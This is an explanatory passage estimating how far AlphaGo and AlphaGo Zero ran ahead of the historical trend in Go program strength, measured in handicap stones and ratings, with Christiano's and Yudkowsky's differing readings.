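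Comparing AlphaGo with other programs makes the jump look much larger. AlphaGo Fan was 1,211 rating points stronger than Crazy Stone, which is more than five years of progress at one stone a year. These two measures are hard to reconcile. If the ratings and the professionals' estimate are both right, Crazy Stone was about seven stones weaker than Lee, yet it had beaten a 9 dan with a four-stone handicap. Games between programs probably exaggerate differences in strength, and a list of famous handicap wins makes the older programs look better than they were.

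By the measure less favourable to the old programs, the extra machines account for about one of the five stones. If the equivalent of four to ten full-time people had been producing one stone of progress a year, DeepMind's 14 or so person-years would account for 1.4 to 3.5 stones. That leaves roughly one to three stones for better ideas. The figure of four to ten people is a guess, and the calculation assumes that effort always produces progress at the same rate, which was not true in the years before MCTS.

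In a similar calculation, Christiano put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan and AlphaGo Fan four or five stones higher. He attributed one of those stones to more hardware during play and concluded that the first win was only slightly ahead of schedule. The later versions impressed him more. He put DeepMind's strongest Go program about 3,200 rating points above the best of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took DeepMind only five. After allowing for hardware and exaggerated ratings, Christiano estimated that the program was about ten years ahead of schedule.

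Yudkowsky suspected that stones had been chosen as the measure in hindsight, to make the progress look smooth. He thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap, and doubted that the early programs had been as strong as their grades implied. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph he was using existed before AlphaGo. His reply addressed the charge of hindsight but not the doubt about the early programs' grades.

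The choice of measure matters most for these later versions. DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero about seven stones above Lee. But in 2026, KataGo was roughly an even match for Shin Jinseo when it gave him two real handicap stones and much more time to think. AlphaGo Zero never played humans in public, so its true handicap is unknown. If it could have given the best player two stones in October 2017, programs had improved by six stones since March 2014, compared with about three and a half under the old trend. AlphaGo Zero would then have been two or three years ahead of the trend rather than ten.
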